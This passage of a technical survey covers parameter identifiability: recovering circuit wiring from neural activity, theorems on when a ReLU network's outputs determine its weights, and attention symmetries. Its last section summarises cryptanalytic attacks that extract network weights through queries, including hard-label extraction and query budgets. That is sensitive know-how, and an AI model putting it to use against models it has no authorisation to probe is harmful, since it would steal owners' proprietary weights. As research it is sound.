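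The table of links narrowed the 192 possible connections from ePT to lPT units to roughly 120, and the search found from the activity alone which of these excite, which inhibit and how strongly. This was much easier than the original problem, because once the modeller knows that an lPT unit depends only on the current activity of at most eight recorded units, finding its weights is close to an ordinary regression.

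Lueckmann and colleagues provided all of the wiring information at once, so their results don't show which part of it mattered most. They also didn't test wiring information that contained mistakes. They conclude that a wiring diagram lets a modeller infer the mechanisms from activity without knowing the strengths or signs of the connections, and they hope to apply this to a real zebrafish whose brain is being mapped. The conclusion holds for a simulation in which they recorded every unit without noise, and they leave partial and noisy recordings to future work.

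### When the true circuit loses to a naive forecast

A wrong model can even forecast better than the true one. Lueckmann and colleagues ran the true circuit with its sensory signals set to zero, to mimic a benchmark in which models receive only past neural activity. It forecast worse than a baseline that repeats each unit's last recorded value.

The fish was watching moving stripes throughout, which kept its neurons active. Without sensory signals, activity decays under the true equations. At rest, an ePT unit loses 1% of its activity at each step, so after 256 steps only $0.99^{256}$, or about 8%, is left. The naive baseline has no mechanism, but it predicts that activity will persist, which is roughly what happened. Once the true circuit received the sensory signals, its error fell to the limit of the computer's precision.

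They describe the true circuit as practically non-identifiable from past activity alone. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because a sensory signal of zero represents no motion rather than unknown motion. A modeller could keep the true circuit and estimate the missing signals from recent activity, and this version might well beat the baseline. The experiment does show that a model can achieve a low forecast error by guessing the unrecorded input instead of describing the circuit.

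### False connections between correlated neurons

Das and Fiete (2020), in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*, found a related error that persists even with unlimited data from every neuron. Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020) describes their simulation of neurons arranged in a ring, all with the same pattern of connections to their neighbours. A single number scaled the strength of all the connections. When the connections were weak, the network mostly responded to its input, as sensory circuits do, but when they were strong it produced its own patterns, as memory circuits do. In the strongly connected networks, a wide range of methods inferred connections between neurons that were highly correlated but not connected.

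Two neurons can be correlated because a third one drives both. A good method should attribute the correlation to the third neuron and infer no direct link between the other two. Das and Fiete found that methods fail to do this when the model used for inference differs from the network's true dynamics, a mismatch they consider inevitable with real brains.

A small example shows how the wrong equation creates a false link. Suppose neuron 3 fires at a rate of 0, 1 or 2. Neurons 1 and 2 each respond with the square of that rate, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A method that assumes straight-line responses is used to predict neuron 1 from neurons 2 and 3. It can't represent the square of neuron 3's rate, but neuron 2's response almost equals that square. With unlimited data, the method therefore gives the non-existent link from neuron 2 to neuron 1 a weight of about 0.96.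 A method that allowed for squares would give that link a weight of zero.

More data of the same kind therefore does not help, which distinguishes this error from the shortage of excitation in the epidemics. Strongly connected networks can also have that shortage. *A Bayesian approach for inferring neuronal connectivity from calcium fluorescent imaging data* (2011) describes a simulated network in which a few neurons strongly drove the rest. The network produced many synchronous bursts and too few different activity patterns, and the inferred connections were wrong even in its weakly coupled part.

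Models fitted to real brain recordings show a bias in the same direction as the zebrafish models. *Resolving Non-identifiability Mitigates Bias in Models of Neural Tuning and Functional Coupling* reports that, in several datasets, common methods often overestimate how much neurons influence each other and underestimate how much they respond to outside variables. Identifying which parameters belong in the model before estimating their values reduced the bias. The wiring description served the same purpose in the zebrafish study, but the researchers took it from the true circuit.

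Das and Fiete also suggest suppressing the network's activity with a simple external drive and recording just after pushing it far from its usual state. They expect that, with enough such data, even simple correlations would give much better estimates than sophisticated methods applied to ordinary activity. As with repeated outbreaks, the benefit comes from observing states the system would not otherwise enter.

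In other networks, ordinary activity is enough. Wakhloo and Mizera (2026), in *Connectivity from activity in spiking neural networks*, derived a way to separate direct connections from indirect ones by their speed. A direct connection produces a fast peak in the correlation between two neurons, while paths through other neurons produce slower ones. At high frequencies, the correlation between neurons $i$ and $j$ is therefore approximately

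$$C_{ij} \approx V_{ij}\,C_{jj} + C_{ii}\,V_{ji}^{*},$$

where $C_{ii}$ and $C_{jj}$ describe each neuron's own fluctuations and the asterisk marks a complex conjugate. $V_{ij}$ is the direct effect of $j$ on $i$, meaning the connection's strength and time course multiplied by the responsiveness of neuron $i$. Each neuron's effect on the other arrives after a delay, and this makes it possible to separate the two terms.

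They tested the method on a simulated network of 1,000 spiking neurons. From 5.6 hours of recordings of 200 of them, they reconstructed the direct connections without using the details of the model. The theory requires neurons to fire largely independently of one another, around stable average rates. It doesn't apply when the whole network moves through a few collective patterns, as happens in the simulated epidemics and probably in Das and Fiete's strongly connected rings. The same network can be in either state depending on its input, so whether the method works depends on when the network is recorded.

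### Wiring diagrams without activity

A connectome is a map of the connections in a brain, usually made from electron microscope images. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built networks whose wiring follows a fruit fly connectome, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). According to *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), the model covers 64 types of cell and has 734 free parameters, which the researchers fitted by training the model to estimate motion in films. The networks correctly predicted what many types of cell respond to, even though the training used no neural recordings. Lappalainen and colleagues found that the approach is more likely to succeed when neurons are sparsely connected.

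These networks received at least as much information about wiring as the zebrafish search did, but that information did not determine how they work. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 of them with the same wiring. Liu (2026) points out in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that two groups among the 50 had almost identical average errors on the task, 5.297 and 5.316, although a type of motion-detecting cell preferred opposite directions in the two groups. Dhawan switched off the output of the fly's main motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5, in all 50 networks. In 40 of them, the behaviour under test survived in at most two of eight film clips. The other ten depended less on those cells.

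A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many contacts they share. It does not show how excitable each neuron is, how strong each contact is or how quickly a neuron reacts, and Liu shows that these unknowns can reverse a conclusion about the wiring. In a model of the part of the fly brain that learns about smells, Liu compared the real output connections with a version in which the cells' identities were shuffled. The real wiring scored 0.09 higher than the shuffled version on remembering what had been learned when Liu tuned the unknown quantities freely for each, but 0.09 lower when Liu allowed only values consistent with independent measurements. With the mix of active cells that imaging studies suggest, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all, which suggests a fault in the model, since real flies do learn.

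In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) found, according to Dhawan's summary, that connectivity alone often doesn't determine a network's dynamics, but that recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can resolve the ambiguity. This probably explains why the zebrafish search succeeded and training the fly networks on a task did not. The search used the wiring and the activity of all 36 units, while the training used the wiring and a task that several mechanisms could perform.

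## What a ReLU network's function determines about its weights

Someone who queries an artificial neural network usually sees only its inputs and outputs, though they can often choose the inputs, whereas the modellers of epidemics and brains recorded every node. Queries could at most reveal the exact output for every possible input, and even that would not distinguish between networks that differ only by reordering or rescaling, the two symmetries of ReLU networks.

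### Changes that no query can detect

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0,\, x_1 - 3).$$

Swapping the two neurons, then doubling the incoming weights of the one that computes $x_1 + x_2$ and halving its outgoing weight, gives

$$f(x_1, x_2) = -\max(0,\, x_1 - 3) + \max(0,\, 2x_1 + 2x_2).$$

The weight matrices now look quite different, but the outputs are unchanged for every input. These two symmetries do little harm because a convention removes them, such as scaling every neuron's incoming weights to length 1 and listing the neurons in a fixed order.

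The network has nine parameters: four incoming weights, two outgoing weights and three biases. Rescaling makes one number per hidden neuron arbitrary, which leaves seven for the function to determine. Grillo and Montúfar prove that in every architecture whose input and hidden layers are at least two neurons wide, some networks have no freedom beyond this rescaling, though others do.

### Neurons that leave no trace

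A neuron in the second hidden layer receives only non-negative numbers, so if its incoming weights and bias are all negative, it never activates and contributes nothing to the network's output. Replacing them with any other negative values would leave that output unchanged.

Duplicated neurons are another case. If two neurons have the same incoming weights and bias, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters: $2\max(0, x) + 3\max(0, x)$ equals $\max(0, x) + 4\max(0, x)$. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, call two neurons twins if the incoming weights and bias of one are a multiple of the other's. When the multiple is negative, the pair can merge into a linear term, because $\max(0, u) - \max(0, -u) = u$. In one of their examples,

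$$x = \max(0,\, x - t) - \max(0,\, t - x) + t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

At $x = t$ one neuron switches on and the other switches off, and the two changes in slope cancel. The output therefore carries no information about $t$.

Neurons that switch at different places can also conceal something. Stock and Gribonval give the example

$$\max(0, -x) + \max(0,\, x - 1) = \max(0, x) + \max(0,\, 1 - x) - 1.$$

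Both networks have one neuron that switches at 0 and one that switches at 1, but the side on which each neuron is active is reversed between the two networks. Reversing a neuron's active side changes its contribution by a linear term, since $\max(0, -u) = \max(0, u) - u$. Here the two linear terms add up to a constant, which the output bias absorbs. For networks with one hidden layer, Stock and Gribonval prove that the network's outputs on some bounded set of inputs determine its weights, up to reordering and rescaling, exactly when the network has no twins and no group of neurons whose linear terms cancel in this way.

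Depth adds another obstacle, since a later layer can hide an earlier one. In an example from Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*,

$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0,\, x + a) - 1 - a\big) = \max(0,\, x - 1) \quad \text{for every } a > 0.$$

The first neuron switches on at $x = -a$, but the second stays off until $x = 1$.

Weights drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of producing exact twins or exact cancellations, but they can produce hidden neurons with positive probability. In the last example, the first neuron stays hidden after a small change to any of the weights. Grillo and Montúfar also construct a region of networks in which every neuron is necessary, yet a continuous range of different weights gives the same function.

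In the title *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, "most" refers to architectures. The theorem shows that nearly every architecture contains a region of identifiable networks, but it doesn't give the size of that region or show that training leads there. This is weaker than Keliger and Horváth's result for epidemics without recovery, where almost every graph is recoverable in principle.

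### How creases reveal the weights

When a neuron does leave a trace in the network's function, the trace is very informative. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its graph consists of flat pieces that meet along creases, where some neuron switches on or off. With two inputs, the creases are lines in the plane. With more inputs, they are hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent of those lines, or pieces of hyperplanes.

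Bona-Pellissier and colleagues work through a network with two hidden layers. Its first layer computes $h_1 = \max(0, x_1)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_2)$, and the output is

$$f = \max(0,\, h_1 - h_2 - 1) + \max(0,\, -h_1 + 2h_2 + 2).$$

| Neuron | Crease where $x_2 < 0$ | Crease where $x_2 > 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, $h_1$ | $x_1 = 0$ | $x_1 = 0$ |
| First layer, $h_2$ | The line $x_2 = 0$ itself | The line $x_2 = 0$ itself |
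| Second layer, first neuron | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1 - x_2 = 1$ |
| Second layer, second neuron | $x_1 = 2$ | $x_1 - 2x_2 = 2$ |

Someone who knows only $f$ can find these creases by looking for changes in slope. The two that run straight across the whole plane belong to the first layer. The equation of each line gives its neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor, and the slopes on either side show where the neuron is active. To the left of $x_1 = 0$, for example, the output doesn't depend on $x_1$, so $h_1$ must be off there.

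The other two creases bend where they cross $x_2 = 0$. A crease bends only where it meets the crease of a neuron in an earlier layer, so the neurons that produce them lie deeper than $h_2$. Below $x_2 = 0$, $h_2$ is off, and the first of these neurons switches at $x_1 = 1$. Above it, $h_2$ equals $x_2$, and the neuron switches at $x_1 - x_2 = 1$. The extra term, $-x_2$, shows that the neuron's connection from $h_2$ is as strong as its connection from $h_1$ and has the opposite sign.

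With a single input, each crease is only a point and cannot bend, so its layer may be impossible to determine. Another of their examples is

$$-\max\big(0,\, 1 - \max(0, x)\big) = \max\big(0,\, 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)\big) - 1.$$

Both sides have creases at 0 and 1, but the first-layer neuron produces the crease at 0 on the left-hand side and the crease at 1 on the right-hand side.

### The theorems and their conditions

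*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves a recovery theorem for networks of any depth. The theorem assumes that the output has a different linear formula on the two sides of every crease, which fails if, for instance, a whole layer is off. It also assumes that the creases of any two connected neurons intersect somewhere. Under these assumptions, the creases determine the number of layers, their widths, and the weights and biases of every hidden layer up to reordering and rescaling, apart from a set of exceptions with probability zero.

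Grillo and Montúfar point out that this theorem rules out only other networks that satisfy its assumptions, and that it leaves the active side of each neuron in the last hidden layer undetermined. The pair of networks above with creases at 0 and 1 and opposite active sides is an example of this ambiguity. Grillo and Montúfar remove the ambiguity by excluding networks in which the linear terms cancel.

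In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) constructed a network for each architecture whose layers never get wider from input to output. The network's creases intersect often enough to identify the layer that produces each one. Any other non-degenerate network with the same architecture and function must then be a copy with its units reordered and rescaled. Reordering and rescaling are therefore the only changes of weights that preserve the function of every network with that architecture, though particular networks can allow others.

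Bona-Pellissier and colleagues instead give conditions that one can check for a given network:

- Each hidden layer's weight matrix has full row rank, so no hidden layer is wider than the one before it.
- Each neuron's crease passes through the interior of the set of values that reach its layer.
- The later layers do not hide the crease.
- The creases from later layers never combine to form a complete hyperplane, which would look like a first-layer crease.

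The small network above satisfies all four, but the crease of the first neuron in its second layer never intersects the line $x_1 = 0$, and Rolnick and Körding's theorem requires that intersection.

| Theorem | Layer widths | Where the function must be known | Alternatives it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Körding | Any | All inputs | Networks that meet the same assumptions |
| Phuong and Lampert | Never increasing, at least 2 | A bounded open set | Almost all networks of the same shape |
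| Bona-Pellissier and colleagues | Never increasing | A set with a non-empty interior | Networks of the same shape that meet the four conditions |
| Grillo and Montúfar | At least 2 | All inputs | All networks of the same shape |

Similar results for other activation functions are much older. According to Grillo and Montúfar, Sussmann gave conditions in 1992 under which the smallest network of sigmoidal neurons for a function is unique. A sigmoidal neuron's output rises smoothly between two limits. In 1994, Fefferman showed that the function of a deep network using the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh$, determines its architecture and weights under mild conditions, up to reordering and changes of sign. The signs are not determined because $\tanh(-u) = -\tanh(u)$, so reversing the signs of all a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the function unchanged.

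### When perfect prediction does imply recovery

Bona-Pellissier and colleagues use their theorem to prove that perfect prediction can show that a network's structure has been recovered. Suppose a network that meets their conditions generates the data, and someone fits a second network of the same shape that also meets them. If the second network's expected prediction error on new cases from the same distribution is exactly zero, it has the same weights as the first, up to reordering and rescaling.

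The difficulty is the word "exactly". A network's output can be very close to zero everywhere while its weights are large:

$$f(x) = 100\big[\max(0, x) - 2\max(0,\, x - 0.0001) + \max(0,\, x - 0.0002)\big].$$

This function is a narrow spike of height 0.01 and is zero everywhere else. A network whose weights are all zero predicts it to within 0.01 for every input. Making the spike lower and steeper brings the two networks' functions closer together but moves their weights further apart. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that sequences of networks that behave this way exist at any depth, for all commonly used activation functions, if the first hidden layer has at least three neurons.

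Comparing slopes as well as outputs would expose the spike, whose sides have a slope of 100. According to the same paper, for some networks with one hidden layer and no biases, if both the outputs and the slopes are close, the weights are close too. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues had no such guarantee for deep ReLU networks.

### Inputs confined to a subspace

The theorems also assume that the inputs vary in every direction. Suppose instead that all inputs satisfy $x_1 = x_2$. A neuron with weights (1, 0) computes $\max(0, x_1)$ and one with weights (0, 1) computes $\max(0, x_2)$, so both give the same output. Any weights that add up to 1, such as (3, −2), also give this output.

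| Input | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0, 1) | Weights (3, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 5 |

Held-out inputs with $x_1 = x_2$ cannot expose the error, however many there are. The single input (1, −1) does so immediately.

The general case needs only one line of algebra. Let $W$ be the first layer's weight matrix and $b$ its biases, and suppose that all inputs lie in a subspace $S$. Take any matrix $D$ with $Dx = 0$ for every $x$ in $S$. Then

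$$\max\big(0,\, (W + D)x + b\big) = \max(0,\, Wx + b) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } S.$$

The first layer's activity is unchanged, so the rest of the network receives the same numbers and gives the same output. If there are $d$ inputs and $S$ has $m$ dimensions, then $d - m$ numbers per first-layer neuron can take any value. This holds for any activation function and any depth, because the argument depends only on the weighted sum that enters the first layer.

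Prasse and Van Mieghem's surrogate graphs obey the same equation. If the vectors $y_1, \dots, y_m$ span $S$, then a false first layer $\hat{W}$ reproduces the outputs whenever

$$\hat{W}y_p = Wy_p \quad \text{for } p = 1, \dots, m,$$

which is the condition $\hat{A}y_p = Ay_p$ with the agitation modes in place of the input directions. A first-layer neuron's weights correspond to a person's incoming links, and the network's inputs correspond to the infection levels. The difference is in what restricts the data. The epidemic itself keeps the infection levels close to a few modes, whereas a person with access to the network can simply submit (1, −1).

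Ordinary datasets contain such restrictions. If the corner pixels are blank in every image of a collection, the weights from those pixels never affect the output on any image in the collection, including held-out ones. Training doesn't determine those weights either. In plain gradient descent, each update to a first-layer neuron's weights is a combination of the inputs, so it lies in $S$. Suppose the neuron above has a fixed outgoing weight of 1 and starts with weights (0.7, −0.2). Training on inputs with $x_1 = x_2$ can correct the sum of the weights from 0.5 to 1 but leaves their difference at 0.9, so the neuron ends at (0.95, 0.05). Its response to (1, −1) is then 0.9, which is set entirely by its random initial weights.

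Weights can also be hard to recover when the inputs lie only near a subspace. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ can differ by up to 0.01, the inputs fill a narrow strip with a non-empty interior, so the theorem of Bona-Pellissier and colleagues applies to the single neuron above, and exact outputs determine its weights. But the outputs for weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) never differ by more than 0.01 on the strip, so modest rounding would still hide the difference, as in the earlier example with inputs (1, 1) and (1, 1.001).

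A wide range of inputs can also miss a neuron's crease. In the two-layer example, $h_2$ is off whenever $x_2$ is negative, so queries from that half of the plane would determine nothing about $h_2$'s outgoing weights, even though the queries vary in both directions.

### Correct predictions everywhere from different weights

Xu, Bastani and Bastani (2021), in *Robust Generalization of Quadratic Neural Networks via Function Identification*, consider what recovering the weights would imply for prediction. In linear regression, if the estimated weights are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones, the prediction error for any input of length at most $r$ is at most $\varepsilon r$, whatever distribution the input comes from. This guarantee requires data that vary in every direction. Otherwise, the weights are not identifiable and the fitted model may fail on other inputs, as (0, 1) did.

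The converse does not hold: a network can predict correctly for all inputs and still have different weights. Xu and colleagues show this for networks whose neurons square their weighted sums instead of applying the ReLU. For example,

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = \left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}\right)^2.$$

One network has a separate neuron for each input, while both neurons in the other combine the two inputs. Rotating the weights further gives infinitely many more networks with the same function. Xu and colleagues prove that with enough sufficiently varied data, training still recovers the function to any desired accuracy on all inputs up to a given size. Passing tests on very different inputs is therefore good evidence that a model has the right function. Whether it has the right weights depends on how many symmetries the architecture has, and in the best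 cases ReLU networks have far fewer than these quadratic networks.

### What a finite sample can determine

Nobody can query every point of an open set, so the four theorems in the table describe an ideal case. Stock and Gribonval prove that if a network with one hidden layer has no twins and no neurons with all-zero incoming or outgoing weights, some finite set of inputs distinguishes it from all sufficiently similar networks except rescaled copies. With $d$ inputs and $n$ hidden neurons, $(d+1)(n+1)$ queries are enough. For a network with 10 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and one output, that is 231 queries, slightly more than the 221 free parameters that remain after accounting for rescaling.

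This is local identifiability, so a very different network may still fit the same sample. For example, the two networks with opposite active sides are each locally identifiable from a finite set, yet they agree on every input. The theorem also doesn't give a way to choose the queries without already knowing the network.

Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, developed tests that apply to a given sample and to networks of any depth. The tests count the independent changes to the weights that would alter the outputs on the sample. This count is the rank of a matrix of derivatives, which a computer can calculate with the same method used in training. If the rank is too low, the sample cannot determine the weights. If it is high enough, no nearby network fits equally well except rescaled copies. In 2023, Bona-Pellissier and colleagues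 wrote that they knew of no result that rules out distant alternatives for a deep ReLU network from a finite sample. The recovery algorithms discussed next choose each query based on the previous answers instead of using a fixed sample.

### How far this reaches transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have much larger symmetries. They process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represent each token as a vector. Components called attention heads determine how much each token draws on the others. A head scores a pair of tokens $x$ and $y$ by computing

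$$x^{\mathsf T} W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}\, y = x^{\mathsf T} (W_Q M)(M^{-1} W_K^{\mathsf T})\, y,$$

where $M$ can be any invertible matrix. The function therefore depends only on the product $W_Q W_K^{\mathsf T}$, never on the two matrices separately. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* lists a second freedom of the same kind, in the matrices that carry information from one token to another, and the freedom to reorder the heads. In a head of size 64, each choice of invertible matrix leaves $64^2 = 4{,}096$ numbers arbitrary, compared with one per neuron in a ReLU layer.

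*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes a proof that, outside a negligible set of weights, two attention layers with several heads compute the same function only if these symmetries relate them. The proof covers attention that ignores token order, and the paper also examines two common ways of encoding that order. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) treats a variant in which groups of heads share some of their matrices, so there is only one pair of invertible matrices to choose per group instead of one per head.

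According to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), no one has established in general whether a deep attention network's function determines its weights up to the known symmetries. The question is open for the non-linear attention that language models use. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) makes some progress by describing which combinations of weights a finite set of observations determines locally, but leaves the extension to several heads for later work. It also leaves open how often trained networks have weights that barely affect the output.

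Two further features of language models keep the ReLU theorems from applying directly. Most current models use smooth activation functions, which leave no creases. Their inputs are also made of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the possible inputs are separate points, and no set of them has an interior. *Deep Normalized Attention* mentions algorithms that recover attention layers from queries, but these need tokens whose entries can be any real numbers.

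*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proves that if two models behave identically, then under standard assumptions an invertible linear map plus a constant shift converts one model's final-layer activity into the other's. This holds because the output is a linear function of the final layer. If $Uh = U'h'$ for every input and the columns of $U'$ are independent, then $h'$ is a linear function of $h$. So any property that a linear classifier can read from one model's final layer can also be read from the other's. But the map can mix all the neurons together, and it doesn't constrain the earlier layers, where the models compute their answers.

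## Extracting weights by querying a network

In practice, an experimenter can send a network only a limited number of queries and gets back rounded outputs or just a label. But the experimenter, unlike an epidemiologist, can choose every input. Attempts to extract weights under these conditions directly test practical identifiability.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated the problem as a form of codebreaking, with the weights as the secret key. Their largest target was a network with one hidden layer and about 100,000 parameters, trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They extracted it in under an hour with about three million queries, or 30 per parameter. On any input, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000003. Researchers have since tried deeper networks and targets that return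 less informative outputs, which are much harder to recover.

### One layer at a time

These attacks depend on the creases in a ReLU network's function, where a neuron switches on or off. The attacker first finds points on the creases of first-layer neurons. The change in slope across a crease gives the neuron's weights up to a common factor. If the slope changes by 3 in the direction of $x_1$ and by 6 in the direction of $x_2$, for example, the weights are proportional to (1, 2). The attacker has to find the sign separately, because the neuron could be active on either side of the crease. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate its output for any input, use the same method on the second layer, and repeat this for the remaining layers.

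Finding each neuron's sign was the bottleneck at first. When a layer was wider than the one before it, the 2020 method had to try combinations of signs, and a layer of 64 neurons has $2^{64}$ possible combinations. Canales-Martínez and colleagues (2024) found a method whose running time grows much more slowly.

Depth causes a different problem, because an inactive neuron's outgoing weights don't affect the network's output. If a neuron is always off at the points where a later neuron switches, those points contain no information about the connection between the two. In *Navigating the Deep*, Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2026) worked around several such gaps and extracted at least eight layers of networks trained on MNIST or on small photographs. Earlier methods had barely reached the third layer of networks of similar width.

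### When only the label is visible

Many classifiers return only a label, such as "dog" or "cat". A label chosen from ten classes carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits of information. The label depends only on which class has the highest score, so scores of 2 and 1 for two classes give the same label as scores of 7 and 6, whereas numerical outputs would distinguish them.

The attacker can still find creases by following the decision boundary, where two labels tie. The boundary is flat as long as no neuron switches, and it usually bends where it crosses a crease. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2025) used these bends in an extraction method they described as polynomial, meaning that the work it requires grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size.

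That claim assumes that a reasonable number of queries will find switching points for every neuron. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute this assumption. If a neuron is active for a share $p$ of random inputs, two random inputs lie on opposite sides of its crease with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is one half for a neuron active half the time, but about two in a million for a neuron that is off for only one input in a million. Ito and colleagues trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons in each hidden layer, and found that the switching probability of each layer's least frequently switching neurons fell roughly exponentially with depth.

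An attacker can leave out neurons that are almost always off with little harm, but a neuron that is always on affects every later layer. When Ito and colleagues left an always-on neuron out of the ninth layer, the estimated weights in the tenth layer were slightly wrong. More data reduced the error at first, but the error then levelled off.

They also proposed a way to handle always-on neurons. Such a neuron never applies its threshold, so it passes on a plain weighted sum, and the creases of the next layer reveal the combined effect. If a layer has only one always-on neuron, this gives its weights up to a common factor. If there are several, it gives only the space their weights span, and any set of weights spanning that space can be used in the extracted network. In one test, they recovered this space almost exactly for 13 always-on neurons in a layer of 256. The extracted network then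 gives the right outputs as long as those neurons stay on, although their individual weights remain unknown.

The answer to the question in the paper's title depends on the goal. The work needed to find every neuron's crease can grow exponentially with depth, though the evidence is from measurements on trained networks, not a proof. Making a copy that behaves correctly on nearly all inputs may still be feasible. The original claim also holds for networks in which every neuron switches often enough.

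All of this assumed noise-free switching points. A year later the same researchers carried out a complete extraction using only labels, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). The four target networks had 784 inputs, 10 possible labels and four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. Two were trained on MNIST and two on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures.

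| Training data and hidden layers | Hidden neurons recovered | Queries | Same label as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 98.5% |
| MNIST, six | 93 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, four | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, six | 95 of 96 | 106 billion | 99.7% |

The four missing neurons were active for at most 1% of random inputs. With each hidden neuron's weights scaled to length 1, every estimate was within 0.00001 of the true weights. This kind of recovery is very strong evidence about structure, but it required many queries. The attack used roughly 390,000 queries per parameter on the four-layer networks, which have about 13,500 parameters, and over seven million per parameter on the six-layer networks.

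One network has the lowest agreement in the last column even though all its hidden neurons were recovered. Ito and colleagues suggest that the remaining disagreements may come from numerical errors or unrecovered neurons, and only the first of these could apply to this network. They measured agreement on random noise, where many inputs may lie close to a decision boundary, so the figures for real images could differ.

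Determining the signs had been the main obstacle. The earlier method compares how soon later neurons switch when the attacker moves away from a crease on either side, and it needs hundreds of switching points per neuron. The new method reuses data the attacker has already collected. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, with 50 switching points per neuron, it got 506 of 510 signs right, compared with 337 for the earlier method. The test used the exact weights of the preceding layers, which a real attacker would have to estimate.

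The 2025 method also has a demonstration that uses only labels, on a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Ito and colleagues point out that the network's designers constructed its weights by hand. The designers made the weight vectors perpendicular to one another and adjusted every neuron to be active about half the time. These choices remove the neurons that rarely switch and make the signs much easier to determine, so the demonstration provides little evidence about trained networks.

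### Other activations and unknown architectures

Some networks use parametric ReLU (PReLU), which multiplies negative inputs by a small learned slope instead of replacing them with zero. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, found that this change undermines earlier methods of determining signs. One of these methods requires finding the side of the crease where changing the neuron's input has no effect on the output, and PReLU has no such side.

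They recover the sign and the slope together, by comparing the network's linear formulas on the two sides of a crease. They tested this on small networks with numerical outputs or probability scores, including some trained on MNIST. The method assumes that all slopes lie between 0 and 1, and a short calculation shows why some such assumption is necessary. Writing $\sigma_s$ for a PReLU with slope $s$,

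$$\sigma_s(-u) = -s\,\sigma_{1/s}(u).$$

A neuron with slope 0.5 computes the same function as one with slope 2, incoming weights of the opposite sign and an outgoing weight multiplied by −0.5. If slopes above 1 were possible, querying the network could not determine the sign of a neuron's incoming weights.

The attacks described so far also assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption for convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. A neuron in a convolutional layer receives input from only a small patch of the image, so most entries in its recovered weight vector are zero. The size of the non-zero patch shows the filter's size, and the distance between the patches of different neurons shows how far the filter moves at each step.

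Liu and colleagues tested networks with two convolutional layers followed by one or two further hidden layers, using either numerical outputs or labels. They recovered every architecture exactly, and the weights as accurately as earlier attacks that had known the architecture in advance. For one network with numerical outputs, the full extraction took less than three minutes and about 1.5 million queries, of which about 210,000 were used to recover the architecture. The architecture is in one respect easier to recover than the weights, because a filter's width is a whole number of pixels and a small error in the estimated weights doesn't change it.

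### Rounding and depth

With numerical outputs, an attacker can detect a crease from three nearby queries:

$$f(x + h) + f(x - h) - 2f(x).$$

This is zero if the function is straight between the three points. If $x$ is on a crease where the slope changes by 1, it equals the step size $h$. The step has to be small, or other neurons may switch within it. If $h = 0.001$ and the outputs are slightly above 1, rounding them in 64-bit arithmetic changes the result by less than one part in a trillion. In 32-bit arithmetic the error can reach about 0.02%. In 16-bit arithmetic, numbers just above 1 are almost 0.001 apart, and the error can be nearly twice the true value.

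Even a tiny error matters, because each layer's estimate depends on the ones before it. Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, prove a bound for a single neuron. If $\theta$ is the angle between the estimated and the true weight vector, then

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ combines the measurement errors with the errors in the layers already recovered, and $\delta$ measures how tightly the observed switching points constrain the least certain direction. Both can get worse with depth: $\varepsilon$ accumulates from layer to layer, and $\delta$ shrinks when the neurons of a deep layer show few different patterns of activity. As in the epidemic equations, a small $\delta$ makes the problem ill-conditioned. If the error merely doubled in each layer, 20 layers would multiply it by about a million.

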